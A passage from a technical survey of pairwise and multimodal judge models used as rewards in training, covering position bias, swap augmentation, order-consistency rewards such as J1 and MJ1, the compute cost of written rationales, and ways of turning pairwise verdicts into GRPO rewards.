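| | guided | 93.4% | 84.1% | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | none | 91.7% | 61.5% | 30.2 |
| | automatic | 92.2% | 64.4% | 27.8 |
| | guided | 95.2% | 86.3% | 8.9 |

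Without a rubric, all three judges lose at least 30 points of accuracy when the images are swapped. Gaps this large mean that the dataset usually puts the preferred image in the same position, because accuracy on a balanced dataset would be about the same in both orders. The strongest model's gap is nearly as large as the smallest model's, so greater general ability does little to remove the bias.

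The automatic rubric narrows the gap by only 2.4 to 4.4 points according to the paper's table, although its text gives 3.0 to 4.8. Fixed criteria had a similarly modest effect on text judges in the SAGE tests.

The guided rubric reduces the difference between forward and reverse accuracy by more than 20 points, but it also raises Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy from 67% to 85%. The d + b model suggests that these changes are related. If every pair were alike and the preferred image always came first in the forward order, Qwen's accuracies would imply a perceived quality gap (d) of 0.85 and an offset (b) of 0.85 without a rubric, and 1.79 and 0.42 with the guided rubric. If only the quality gap had grown, the difference between forward and reverse accuracy would still have fallen to about 21 points. So roughly half of the reduction could come from better judgments of what people prefer on this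 benchmark, and the rest from a weaker preference for one slot.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) combines rubrics with training. Its text judge, Rubric-ARM, performs consistently when the researchers keep, reverse or randomise the order of the answers. By contrast, RRM-7B, a reward model that reasons before its verdict, scores 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other on an instruction-following test. Rubric-ARM was also trained with reinforcement learning, so its stability can't be attributed to the rubric alone. When Rubric-ARM supplies rewards for training another model, the researchers still randomise the order as a precaution.

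### Balanced labels and swapped copies

If the first answer is usually better in the training set, a judge learns to pick the first answer. Balancing the labels prevents this, but it doesn't remove a preference the model already has. The multimodal judge in *MJ1* picked response A about twice as often as response B within each training batch, even though each was correct equally often.

Such a preference can persist because the reward barely discourages it. On pairs the judge can't tell apart, always picking A earns the reward half the time, as does picking at random, so training favours neither habit. Even on pairs where the judge detects a difference, the bias lowers the average reward only slightly. The next table uses the d + b model with independently sampled verdicts to compare the average reward of an unbiased judge with that of a judge whose offset is 0.5.

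| What earns a reward of 1 | Gap of 0.3: unbiased | Gap of 0.3: biased | Gap of 1.0: unbiased | Gap of 1.0: biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict in one random order | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.731 | 0.720 |
| Correct verdict in both orders | 0.330 | 0.311 | 0.534 | 0.509 |
| Same answer chosen in both orders | 0.511 | 0.481 | 0.607 | 0.578 |

When the judge needs only one correct verdict, position bias lowers its score by 0.004 on the close pair and 0.011 on the other pair. Random variation between sampled rationales could easily hide differences this small. The bias lowers the score more under both rules that use a second presentation order, particularly on the close pair.

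Zhu and colleagues train JudgeLM to imitate GPT-4's scores and explanations, and use swap augmentation to reduce its position bias. For each training example, they add a copy with the two answers swapped. In the copy, they also swap the scores and the references to "Answer 1" and "Answer 2" in GPT-4's judgment. JudgeLM therefore trains on examples in which the same answer wins from both positions.

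They tested this with a 7B judge and 3,500 training examples:

| Training | Agreement with GPT-4 | Order consistency | Favours first slot | Favours second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first | 75.9% | 73.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% |
| Scores first, with swapped copies | 76.5% | 78.9% | 15.3% | 5.8% |
| Explanation first | 75.5% | 74.4% | 15.1% | 10.6% |

Adding copies of the training examples with the two responses swapped raises consistency by 5.4 points and hardly changes agreement with GPT-4. The copies need no new labels and add no computation when the judge is used, but the verdict still depends on the order of the responses for about a fifth of pairs. Training on 10,000 original examples instead of 3,500 gives about the same consistency (78.3%) and raises agreement more, to 78.9%. A 33B judge trained on the original 3,500 examples has higher consistency, at 85.2%.

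Writing the explanation before the scores reduces the difference between first-slot and second-slot bias from 13.1 to 4.5 points, but raises consistency by less than a point. The judge still changes its verdict almost as often when the responses swap slots, but the changes are spread more evenly between the two slots.

### Rewards for order consistency

J1 introduced a reward that depends on the judge's verdicts in both response orders. Each pair appears twice in the same training batch, once in each order, and the judge gets a reward of 1 if it is correct both times and 0 otherwise.

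J1 also compares this reward with simpler training, which makes it one of the few controlled tests of the idea. All three trained judges below start from Llama-3.1-8B, and the results are for PPE Correctness. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the two columns before it.

| Training | Average accuracy over both orders | Correct in both | Flip rate | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% | 25.7% |
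| Each pair in one random order | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% | 25.0% |
| Each pair in both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% |

Training on every pair in both orders did not change the flip rate here, although JudgeLM benefited from similar swapped copies. The difference may be because imitation directly teaches the correct output for each order, while reinforcement learning only reinforces verdicts the judge happens to get right.

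The consistency reward lowered the flip rate by 8.1 points without raising average accuracy. Pairs that became correct in both orders account for 4.8 of those points, and pairs that became wrong in both account for the other 3.3. A low flip rate therefore does not mean that a judge is accurate. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same data with DPO, has an even lower flip rate of 25.7%, but it is wrong in both orders on about 37% of pairs.

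The results are less clear on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs. Training on both orders reduced the flip rate from 32.9% to 27.7%, and the consistency reward reduced it only slightly further, to 26.0%. Accuracy in the two orders was 63.1% and 51.4% without the consistency reward, and 52.3% and 64.6% with it. The gap is about the same size but in the opposite direction, so the reward seems to have reversed the judge's position preference on this benchmark instead of removing it.

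J1's main benchmark results come from the version trained on both response orders without the consistency reward, so they are not evidence that the reward works.

*ConsistRM* (2026) also uses consistency in training, but to produce better training labels for a text judge. This raises the judge's consistency score by 5.3 points, compared with 1.4 for plain fine-tuning. The paper suggests that on hard examples, plain fine-tuning teaches the judge to link prompts with answers instead of reasoning about them.

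### MJ1

MJ1 extends J1's idea to responses with images. Its designers start from evidence that a multimodal model pays less attention to an image as its output gets longer. A judge that gives its verdict after a long rationale might then rely mostly on the text it has just written. MJ1 therefore works through five stages, with the images first:

1. **Observations:** describe the images in the prompt and in each response.
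2. **Claims:** list what each response states or shows that can be checked.
3. **Verification:** compare each claim with the observations.
4. **Evaluation:** compare the responses on criteria for the task, such as whether an edit follows the instruction and leaves the rest of the picture alone.
5. **Scores:** give each response a whole number from 1 to 10, with no ties.

The researchers first tried this structure as a prompt for an untrained model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, on 500 items from each of two parts of Multimodal RewardBench 2. Accuracy rose from 62.4% with free-form reasoning to 66.2% with the structure on image editing, and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the second gain could easily be due to chance.

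During training, the model first imitates another model's rationales, then learns through GRPO. The 70,000 training examples consist of 38,000 on image editing, 12,000 on image generation and 20,000 on visual reasoning. The model writes 32 judgments for each example.

To test a judgment for consistency, the researchers swap the two responses in the prompt and every reference to A and B in the observations, claims and verification. They then delete the evaluation and scores and have the model write both again at temperature 0. The judgment passes if the model still prefers the same response, which now has the other label.

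The reward has three parts:

Reward = Format + Correctness + Consistency

The reward gives up to 0.2 for following the required format, and 0 or 1 each for correctness and consistency. An output without readable scores gets zero reward. The next table compares this reward with J1's rule, assuming perfect format.

| Original verdict | Verdict after the swap | MJ1's reward | J1's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
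| Correct | Correct | 2.2 | 1 |
| Correct | Wrong | 1.2 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1.2 | 0 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.2 | 0 |

MJ1 gives a wrong verdict that stays the same when the responses are swapped the same reward as a correct verdict that changes. A model can therefore raise its reward on a hard pair by becoming consistent without becoming correct. Suppose that 1 of the 32 judgments is correct and consistent, 15 are wrong but consistent, and 16 are wrong and inconsistent. The mean reward is then 0.73, ignoring the swapped copies, which also count towards the group's average. The consistent errors earn 0.47 more than this mean, so training makes them more likely. MJ1 skips any pair on which all 32 judgments are wrong, but a single correct judgment keeps the pair in training.

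J1's rule avoids this problem but rewards fewer outputs. If a judge is right 60% of the time in each order and the verdicts are independent, only 36% of its attempts receive a reward. On very hard pairs, almost every group would receive only zeros and provide no learning signal. MJ1's additive reward provides a signal more often but sometimes reinforces the wrong verdict. MJ1 could combine the two approaches by multiplying its consistency term by correctness, just as R1-Reward's formula counts agreement between rationale and verdict only when the verdict is correct. The first two rows of the table would stay the same, and the third would fall to 0.2.

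The swap is also incomplete because it reuses the judge's original observations, so it tests only whether the last two stages depend on order. It can't detect position bias in the observations themselves. Suppose the judge inspects the first image more closely than the second, notes a distorted hand only in the first, and prefers the second. After the swap, the note about the hand moves with its image, so the judge prefers the same image again and the judgment passes. If the judge had started again with the images exchanged, it might have inspected the other image more closely and found a different fault.

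Regenerating only the end of each judgment saves computation because the model doesn't rewrite the observations, claims and verification for each of the 32 copies. The researchers could check this shortcut by rerunning the full judgment on a small sample of pairs and comparing the two flip rates.

The paper reports that the consistency reward brought the two-to-one preference for A close to parity. This improves the overall balance, but opposite biases on different pairs could still be cancelling out. The paper does not report a flip rate or both-order accuracy for the trained model.

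The researchers also tested whether consistency is related to the model's use of the images. They gave the untrained model the MJ1 prompt with the correct images, images from other items, or a blank grey square. Consistency was highest with the correct images, lower with the blank square and lowest with the wrong images. Accuracy fell close to chance with either the blank square or the wrong images.

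The researchers conclude that consistency measures whether the reasoning fits the images, but there is a simpler explanation. Without the right images, the judge has little evidence to separate the responses, so it perceives a small quality gap and its slot preference decides more verdicts. That would lower consistency even if the measure had no special connection to images. The test also used a model without consistency training, so it can't show that rewarding consistency makes a judge look more carefully. The researchers acknowledge that a model could learn to write coherent reasoning that flips correctly when the responses are swapped but ignores the image.

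MJ1's final results on Multimodal RewardBench 2 are strong for a model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token:

| Judge | Image generation | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Visual reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, untrained | 60.0% | 59.5% | 57.3% | 57.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
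| MJ1 | 80.2% | 78.1% | 73.5% | 76.4% | 77.0% |

MJ1 beats Gemini 3 Pro on image generation and editing but trails it by about 3 points on the other two tasks. Its average lead of 0.7 points is too small to establish which judge is better overall. MJ1's training data contains no examples of mixed text and images, which may explain why it does worst on that task.

Training improved MJ1's average by 18.5 points, but the paper doesn't show how much the consistency reward contributed, because it doesn't include an otherwise identical model trained without it. Imitation, the five-stage structure and the correctness reward could account for most of the gain. J1 does include this comparison, and there the consistency reward reduced flips but left average accuracy unchanged. If the same is true of MJ1, the reward made its verdicts more stable, but the gain in accuracy came from the rest of the training.

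### Judging the judge's own analysis

In *ReflectRM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a text judge to recognise good analysis, assuming that a better analysis depends less on the order of the answers. They don't reward order consistency itself. The judge writes eight analyses of the same pair. If some reach the correct verdict and others the wrong one, the researchers take one of each and train the judge to prefer the analysis with the correct verdict. About a fifth of the training examples are of this type, and the rest are ordinary preference pairs.

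In use, the judge again writes eight analyses. The one it generated with the most confidence becomes the reference, and the judge compares each of the other seven with it. The analyses that beat the reference vote on the final verdict, and the reference votes only if no analysis beats it or the vote is tied. Each verdict takes 15 generations.

Comparing two analyses is a pairwise judgment, so it can also have position bias. The researchers show each analysis and the reference in random order. This keeps the reference from always having the favored position, but it doesn't make the individual comparisons reliable.

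ReflectRM improves both-order accuracy by 10.2 points over its own untrained base model, Qwen3-4B. The abstract describes this as an improvement in position bias over "leading" generative reward models, but both-order accuracy also rises when a judge becomes more accurate. If the ordinary test presents the answers in random order, the flip rate is roughly twice the difference between ordinary accuracy and both-order accuracy. The next table gives the paper's both-order accuracy over five benchmarks and this estimate for the four with both figures.

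| Judge | 4B: both-order accuracy | 4B: estimated flip rate | 8B: both-order accuracy | 8B: estimated flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.3% | 34% | 59.8% | 27% |
| Reinforcement learning on preferences | 59.7% | 24% | 61.0% | 24% |
| Adding pairs of analyses to training | 61.7% | 23% | 62.5% | 24% |
| Full method, with 15 generations | 64.5% | 19% | 63.7% | 24% |

For the 4B judge, ordinary reinforcement learning produces most of the drop in flips, and the full method lowers the flip rate by about 5 more points. The 8B judge flips about as often with the full method as with ordinary training, so its higher both-order accuracy comes from judging more pairs correctly. Learning to assess its own analyses seems to make the larger judge more accurate but not less sensitive to order.

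## What written reasoning costs

A language model reads much faster than it writes. All the tokens of a prompt are available at the start, so the model can process them together. When it writes, each token depends on the ones before it, so a 500-token rationale takes 500 sequential steps. A model with a scalar reward head reads one answer at a time and scores it without writing anything, while a reasoning judge reads two answers and then writes a rationale.

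The amount of writing grows with the number of judgments:

judgments = pairs × orders × votes

written tokens = judgments × tokens per rationale

Suppose a policy samples eight answers to one prompt during GRPO. Judging every pair in both orders takes 56 judgments. If each rationale is 500 tokens long, the judge generates 28,000 tokens for that prompt.

| Method, for eight answers | Model runs per prompt | Tokens written per prompt | Tokens written for 256 prompts |
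|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge, one order | 28 | 14,000 | 3.6 million |
| Judge, both orders | 56 | 28,000 | 7.2 million |
| Judge, both orders, five votes | 280 | 140,000 | 35.8 million |

Comparing 16 answers takes 16 readings with the scalar head and 240 judgments with the judge, unless the developer compares only some of the pairs. Voting multiplies the total, so getting R1-Reward's gains from 15 votes requires 15 times as much writing.

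The assumed 500 tokens is on the low side. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 582 to 721 tokens for an 8-billion-parameter text judge that works through a rubric. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 900 to 1,100 for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge.

The policy also has to write its answers. Eight answers of 300 tokens come to 2,400 tokens, so the judge in the example writes almost 12 times as much as the policy. *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (2026) cites measurements in which generating answers takes over 85% of a training step and updating the policy takes roughly another 10%. The remaining few percent is enough time for a scalar head to score the answers, but a reasoning judge of similar size to the policy could take longer than any other part of the step. The gap is smaller if the policy also reasons at length,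 and at 3,500 tokens per answer the two would write equal amounts.

### Reading the same image many times

Repeated processing matters more with images than with text. If an image takes 1,000 tokens, the question 100 and each answer 300, a scalar head processes 1,400 tokens per answer, or 11,200 for all eight. The judge processes 1,700 tokens per judgment, or 95,200 for all 56, and 56,000 of those come from processing the same image 56 times.

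Software can avoid much of this by storing the model's internal states for the start of a prompt and reusing them. If the image and question come first, the judge processes them once and then processes only the answers, which reduces the total to 34,700 tokens. This doesn't work if the image comes after the answers, because the states for the image then depend on which answers came before it. The layout that processes the fewest tokens may not be the least biased, since moving the source text can change which slot a judge favours.

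When the candidates are themselves images or videos, each judgment involves reading two of them, so 56 judgments require 112 readings, compared with 8 for a scalar head. Storing states helps less here, because the judge can reuse its reading of the first candidate for all seven opponents but must read the second candidate afresh each time. That still leaves 64 readings, or 640,000 tokens for one prompt if each video takes 10,000 tokens. Long inputs also slow the writing, because each new token attends to all the visual tokens before it.

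### Measured times

Reward models take measurable time to process an image even when they write no reasoning. *DiT-Reward* (2026) reports 89 milliseconds per image for HPSv3, a reward model that scores generated images, on one recent Nvidia graphics processor (GPU). DiT-Reward takes 154 milliseconds from pixels but 54 from the image generator's compressed form, which skips the conversion to pixels. At HPSv3's speed, scoring eight images takes about 0.7 seconds.

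Judges take far longer when they write out their reasoning. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained text judges that can either name the winner in one token or reason first. The 8B judge takes 0.12 seconds for an immediate verdict and 27.0 seconds with reasoning, about 230 times as long. The 4B judge takes 0.05 seconds and 21.5 seconds.

These ratios overstate the difference in a large training run, because a GPU that writes one rationale at a time is mostly idle, and serving software can write many at once. Yuan and colleagues ran their rubric judge on 716 inputs with five votes each. On eight GPUs, this took 8,196 seconds with ordinary software and 540 seconds with vLLM, which is built to serve many requests at once. The vLLM run used about 1.2 GPU-seconds per written judgment.

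At that rate, the rewards for a single training step, with 56 judgments for each of 256 prompts, would take 4.8 GPU-hours, or 36 minutes on eight GPUs. *Think Twice* (2025), which proposes a judge that reviews its own first assessment, reports that a 7B scalar model takes 0.015 seconds per answer on two Nvidia H100 GPUs, so scoring all 2,048 answers one after another would take about half a minute. The comparison is rough because the hardware and models differ, and images would add time to both methods.

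*Think Twice* argues that this delay matters less in asynchronous training, where the judge scores some answers while the policy generates others. That can keep the policy from waiting, but the judge still needs the same computation. If the judge can't keep up, the policy learns from answers that an older version of itself wrote.

### Shorter rationales

The most direct way to reduce computation is to write less. R1-Reward's outputs became shorter during reinforcement learning, and MR. Judge's training included a length limit. But a judge that compares two answers in writing on several criteria will still need a few hundred tokens.

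Yuan and colleagues go further with LatentGRM, a text judge that replaces about eight written tokens with one numerical state. A language model normally picks one token at each step and takes it as its next input. LatentGRM instead takes in a weighted mixture of several tokens, which can carry more information than a single word. Training has two stages:

1. An encoder compresses a written evaluation piece by piece, cutting where possible at the end of a criterion, sentence or clause. A decoder learns to recover the rest of the evaluation and the verdict from the compressed part.
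2. The judge learns to produce the compressed states itself, one after another, and then name the winner.

On four sets of text comparisons, LatentGRM-8B took 64 to 79 steps per judgment, while a judge trained on the same data to write its evaluations took 582 to 721. With five votes, the written judge took 6.1 to 7.0 times as long in total. LatentGRM-8B's accuracy averaged 69.0% over eight benchmarks, compared with 68.1% for the written judge. Five votes from LatentGRM-8B also take fewer steps than one written evaluation, which scored 65.0%.

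Time falls less than the number of steps because the judge still has to read its input. A ninefold cut in steps and a 6.5-fold cut in time imply that reading and other fixed work took about 5% as long as writing did before the cut. If images made the fixed work take four times as long, the same cut in steps would make the judge about 3.8 times faster. Shortening rationales should therefore speed up multimodal judges less than these text results suggest.

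LatentGRM also loses the readable rationale. A separate model can translate the states back into text, and it recovered the verdict on each criterion with an F1 score of 98.9%. But that test used states compressed from existing written evaluations, so it is weak evidence about the states the judge produces on its own.

### Reasoning in training only

A judge might learn from rationales and then stop writing them. The researchers behind *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* tested this by asking the trained UnifiedReward-Think for an immediate verdict. They also trained the same starting model with GRPO on verdicts alone. These are the results on VL-RewardBench:

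| Judge | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward, the starting model | 58.1% | 65.1% | 67.5% | 66.6% |
| GRPO on verdicts only | 59.1% | 65.5% | 69.0% | 67.4% |
| UnifiedReward-Think, verdict only | 70.5% | 65.4% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| UnifiedReward-Think, with rationale | 72.7% | 66.0% | 73.8% | 72.3% |

When the judge doesn't write a rationale, it keeps 4.7 of the 5.7 points it gained on the macro average. Results on generated images and videos are similar. On GenAI-Bench videos, excluding ties, accuracy is 82.3% with a rationale, 81.6% without one and 77.2% for the starting model. The rationale therefore seems to help mostly during training, and a developer could cut nearly all of the text the judge writes and lose about one point of accuracy.

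The comparison with verdict-only training is less reliable. UnifiedReward-Think also had supervised training on its own correct outputs, which the verdict-only model did not. GRPO also works poorly for bare verdicts, because a judge that is fairly confident about a pair will give the same verdict in all eight samples and learn nothing from them. Ordinary supervised training on the same labels would have been a stronger control.

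Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, apply the idea to a scalar head. Their model, JRM, judges edited images. Like the critique-then-score design, it has both a scoring head and a language head, and training combines their losses:

loss = 0.3 × ranking loss + 0.7 × language loss

JRM is trained with a ranking loss on human preferences and a language loss for predicting explanations that GPT-5 wrote for 200,000 training samples. In use, the developer drops the language head and JRM outputs only a score, so it needs the same computation per image as an ordinary scalar model. The explanations only have to be written once. If each had 500 tokens, GPT-5 would have written 100 million tokens, about as many as the pairwise judge in the example writes in 14 training steps.

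Yang and colleagues kept the images, preference labels and architecture fixed and changed only the text that the language head learned to predict. The second column covers the image-editing part of Multimodal RewardBench 2.

| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench | Multimodal RewardBench 2, editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| Neutral captions | 82.3% | 67.1% |
| Explanations from other samples | 68.3% | 59.2% |
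| Explanations written without seeing the human score | 84.0% | 68.2% |
| Explanations written to fit the human score | 85.1% | 69.3% |

Neutral captions, which describe the edit without judging it, provide about half of the gain, so part of the benefit comes from learning to describe images. The rest requires an evaluation of the right sample, and shuffled explanations do worse than none. The improvement also carried over to training an image editor. The editor gained 1.00 point on GEdit-Bench, a test of image editing, when trained with JRM's scores, and 0.82 when trained with scores from the version of JRM that had no text supervision.

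### Extra work on inconsistent pairs

Jwa and colleagues keep the written judgment but reserve the most computationally intensive steps for pairs on which the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. The judge first evaluates each pair in both orders. If it prefers the same answer both times, that verdict stands. Otherwise, it writes instructions for that pair, judges again, and comments on its own performance. After every four such cases, it revises a general set of instructions that it uses for later pairs. The method needs no labels or training.

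The table gives results with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on VL-RewardBench (VL) and 1,000 items from Multimodal RewardBench (MM). Accuracy is for one random order.

| Method | VL accuracy | VL order consistency | VL both-order accuracy | MM accuracy | MM order consistency | MM both-order accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 62.9% | 80.1% | 52.9% | 80.8% | 86.3% | 74.7% | 1.0 |
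| Vote of five | 62.7% | 81.0% | 53.7% | 82.8% | 89.1% | 76.9% | 5.0 |
| Learning from every pair | 74.5% | 80.5% | 64.6% | 79.9% | 84.6% | 72.7% | 10.9 |
| Learning from inconsistent pairs | 67.6% | 94.0% | 64.8% | 83.6% | 94.7% | 80.8% | 3.9 |

The selective method does better than a vote of five on every measure and uses less compute. On VL-RewardBench, the flip rate falls by 13.9 points. Pairs that became right in both orders account for 11.9 points and pairs that became wrong in both for 2.0, so most of the gain in consistency comes from correct judgments.

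GPT-4.1 was wrong in both orders on 27% of the VL-RewardBench pairs, and the selective method leaves all of these errors unchanged. This is probably why learning from every pair reaches a higher accuracy on this benchmark.

The two initial judgments account for 2.0 of the 3.9 units of processing, so a developer who already judges both orders would need about twice as much processing as before. The researchers measured processing as the number of text characters read and written, weighting both equally. This leaves out image tokens, which extra calls may have to read again.

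The cost also depends on how often the judge is inconsistent. It was 3.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro but 15.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed its verdict on more than half of the pairs. Claude's accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 47.3% to 70.3%, but the starting figure is odd because Claude's both-order accuracy and consistency imply about 58% in a random order. Some of its original outputs may have contained no readable verdict, in which case part of the gain came from fixing the format.

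### Deciding case by case whether to reason

Checking both orders takes two judgments per pair, even when the pair is easy. Newer text judges use a check that takes less computation, naming a winner in the first token and reasoning only if the two options have close probabilities at that token.

CAMEL, a 14B judge, measures its confidence as the gap between the log-probabilities of "A" and "B". It stops if the gap is at least 5, a probability of about 99.3% for one answer. Otherwise it writes a reflection and gives a second verdict. To keep the reflection from just defending the first verdict, Zhu, Xu and colleagues train on each pair twice, once with "A" forced as the opening verdict and once with "B", and reward only the final verdict. A model trained without this step scores almost the same when it always reflects (82.7% against 82.9%), although they call the step crucial.

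Wu and colleagues' judge, F/S-RM, reasons only if two signals both show low confidence. The signals are the difference between the probabilities of "A" and "B" and the total probability assigned to unrelated tokens. Adding the word "tie" to the end of the prompt switches the judge to reasoning, so it can reuse its processing of everything before that word. That would be especially useful with images.

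The next table gives average accuracy over three text benchmarks, RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

| Judge | Never reasons | Decides case by case | Always reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL 14B | 76.8% | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| F/S-RM 4B | 76.9% | 81.4% | 81.5% |
| F/S-RM 8B | 77.6% | 84.3% | 84.2% |

The 82.9% in CAMEL's abstract belongs to the version that always reflects. Its selective version gives up 1.8 points, and the paper shows the saving in tokens as a curve instead of a single figure. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) triggers reasoning when several parallel outputs fail to converge, and its abstract calls the reduction in cost substantial without giving a number. Wu and colleagues provide the clearest measurements, here for the 8B judge running one case at a time on an Nvidia A100:

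| Benchmark | Accuracy, case by case | Accuracy, always reasoning | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.0% | 91.9% | 39.1% | 44.0% |
| RM-Bench | 87.9% | 88.2% | 22.3% | 35.2% |
| JudgeBench | 73.0% | 72.4% | 6.2% | 9.5% |
| Average | 84.3% | 84.2% | 22.5% | 27.1% |

The judge answered immediately on 5,687 of 14,632 pairs and got 214 of those immediate answers wrong. Reasoning would have corrected only 64 of those errors, so the confidence check loses very little accuracy.

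On JudgeBench, the immediate verdicts are right on 64.6% of pairs and the reasoned ones on 72.1%. Wu and colleagues also calculate that choosing the better of the two modes on every pair would give 90.3%, and they see room for better routing. But two judges with these accuracies and unrelated errors would both be wrong on about 10% of pairs, so choosing the better judge each time would give almost the same score. The 90.3% figure therefore doesn't show that the model can tell which mode to trust.

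The savings shrink as the pairs get harder. Pairs in reinforcement learning tend to be close in quality, so JudgeBench's 6% may be a better guide to the savings there than RewardBench's 39%. A judge that reasons on most of the 56 comparisons still writes most of the 28,000 tokens.

Position bias can also distort the confidence check, because a strongly biased judge can look confident about two equally good answers. In the d + b model, Claude Haiku 4.5's estimated 99% preference for the second of two equally good summaries corresponds to an offset of about 4.6, so a quality gap of only 0.4 in favour of the second answer would pass CAMEL's threshold of 5. Averaging the one-token log-odds over both orders would require a second reading but no extra writing. The judge could then reason only about pairs where the preference itself is weak.

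## From pairwise verdicts to a training reward

GRPO needs a numerical reward for every answer in a group, but a pairwise judge only picks the better of two answers. The simplest way to get a reward is to have the judge compare each answer with one reference answer and use the probability it assigns to the answer's label. This works poorly for judges that reason before giving a verdict, because writing a rationale pushes their probabilities towards 0 or 1.

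Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, measured how much this matters. They trained a scalar model and a reasoning judge, both with 3 billion parameters, on the same 40,500 text preferences, then used each to train an 8B policy with GRPO. The reasoning judge was clearly better at ranking pairs. But when its label probabilities served as rewards, the policy scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a text benchmark judged by a model, compared with 30.5% for the policy trained with the scalar model. When the researchers instead rewarded each answer for how many others in its group it beat, the score rose to 36.4%. The judge was the same in both cases, so the gain came from how they turned its verdicts into rewards. Some of the gain may reflect extra judging, since each answer took part in several comparisons instead of one.

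### Scores from four answers

Suppose a policy writes four answers, labeled A to D from best to worst, and the judge compares all six pairs. If every verdict is right, the answers win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.12, so the GRPO advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

Now suppose the judge has position bias. It rates the answers 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, has an offset of 0.5 towards the first slot, and always gives its more likely verdict. Neighbouring answers differ by only 0.3, so whichever comes first wins. The wider gaps of 0.6 and 0.9 exceed the offset, and the judge gets those pairs right. The scores then depend on how the developer presents the pairs:

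| Presentation | Wins for A, B, C, D | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Once, better answer first | 3, 2, 1, 0 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Once, worse answer first | 2, 2, 1, 1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Both orders, averaged | 2.5, 2, 1, 0.5 | +1.26, +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |

When the worse answer comes first, training can no longer distinguish A from B, or C from D. Position bias also creates a cycle: B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B. Averaging the results from both orders restores the correct ranking.

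A judge that always picks the first slot would give the four answers 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins in the order they were sampled, whatever their quality. These scores would produce advantages as large as those from a perfect ranking, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Win counts also don't measure how much better one answer is than another. A perfectly accurate judge gives A three wins and B two whether A is far better or barely better, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that differences in wins reflect differences in quality.

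Scoring answers one at a time has a related problem. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that as a policy improves, its answers become more alike and a judge gives them similar scores, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. Random variation in the scores can then be as large as the real differences, and GRPO's normalisation amplifies both. Ranking spreads the rewards out again, but it helps only if the judge can tell which of two similar answers is better.

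Cycles can also arise without position bias. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while all three beat D, the wins are 2, 2, 2 and 0. The advantages are +0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for D, so the update reinforces A, B and C equally.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a judge's preferences among answers from three models form a cycle. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were cyclic on 4.0% of instructions when the models differed clearly in ability and on 8.5% when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was 21% to 23% in every setting. Three coin flips produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was hardly more consistent than chance. The researchers still found cycles after averaging both orders of every pair, and they conclude that position bias is only one of the causes.

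To repair cycles, RRC has the judge vote on each pair several times and looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes, an approach known as the Kemeny rule. Suppose that, with eight votes on each pair, A beats B in seven, B beats C in six, and C beats A in five. The ranking A, B, C contradicts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 votes, while C, A, B contradicts 10 and B, C, A contradicts 12. The method therefore drops C's win over A, the narrowest of the three. In practice it uses a faster approximation that settles the order of the most one-sided pairs first.

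RRC's repeated votes all use the same input, so taking the majority doesn't remove position bias. The developer would still need to swap the order of the answers.

### Generative RLHF-V

*Generative RLHF-V* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains multimodal policies using comparisons within a group of responses. The judges are Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. For each pair, the judge writes criteria suited to the question, called principles, compares the responses on them, and scores each response from 1 to 10. The judge is itself trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 if the response that people preferred scores higher and −1 if it scores lower or the scores tie.

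The researchers also tried giving the judge the principles that annotators had followed. This raised accuracy from 79% to 83% on the dataset the judge was trained on, but lowered it by 3 to 5 points on three other preference datasets. Policies trained with this judge also did worse on all five benchmarks, by 1.4 to 8.2 points. In the cases the researchers examined, the judge with fixed principles applied them rigidly, while the judge without them wrote criteria that suited each pair of responses.

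The judge's scores become rewards through grouped comparison. The policy writes k answers to a prompt, and the reward for answer i is its average score against every other answer, in both orders:

S(i) = [1 / (2(k − 1))] × Σ over j ≠ i of [score of i when i comes first + score of i when j comes first]

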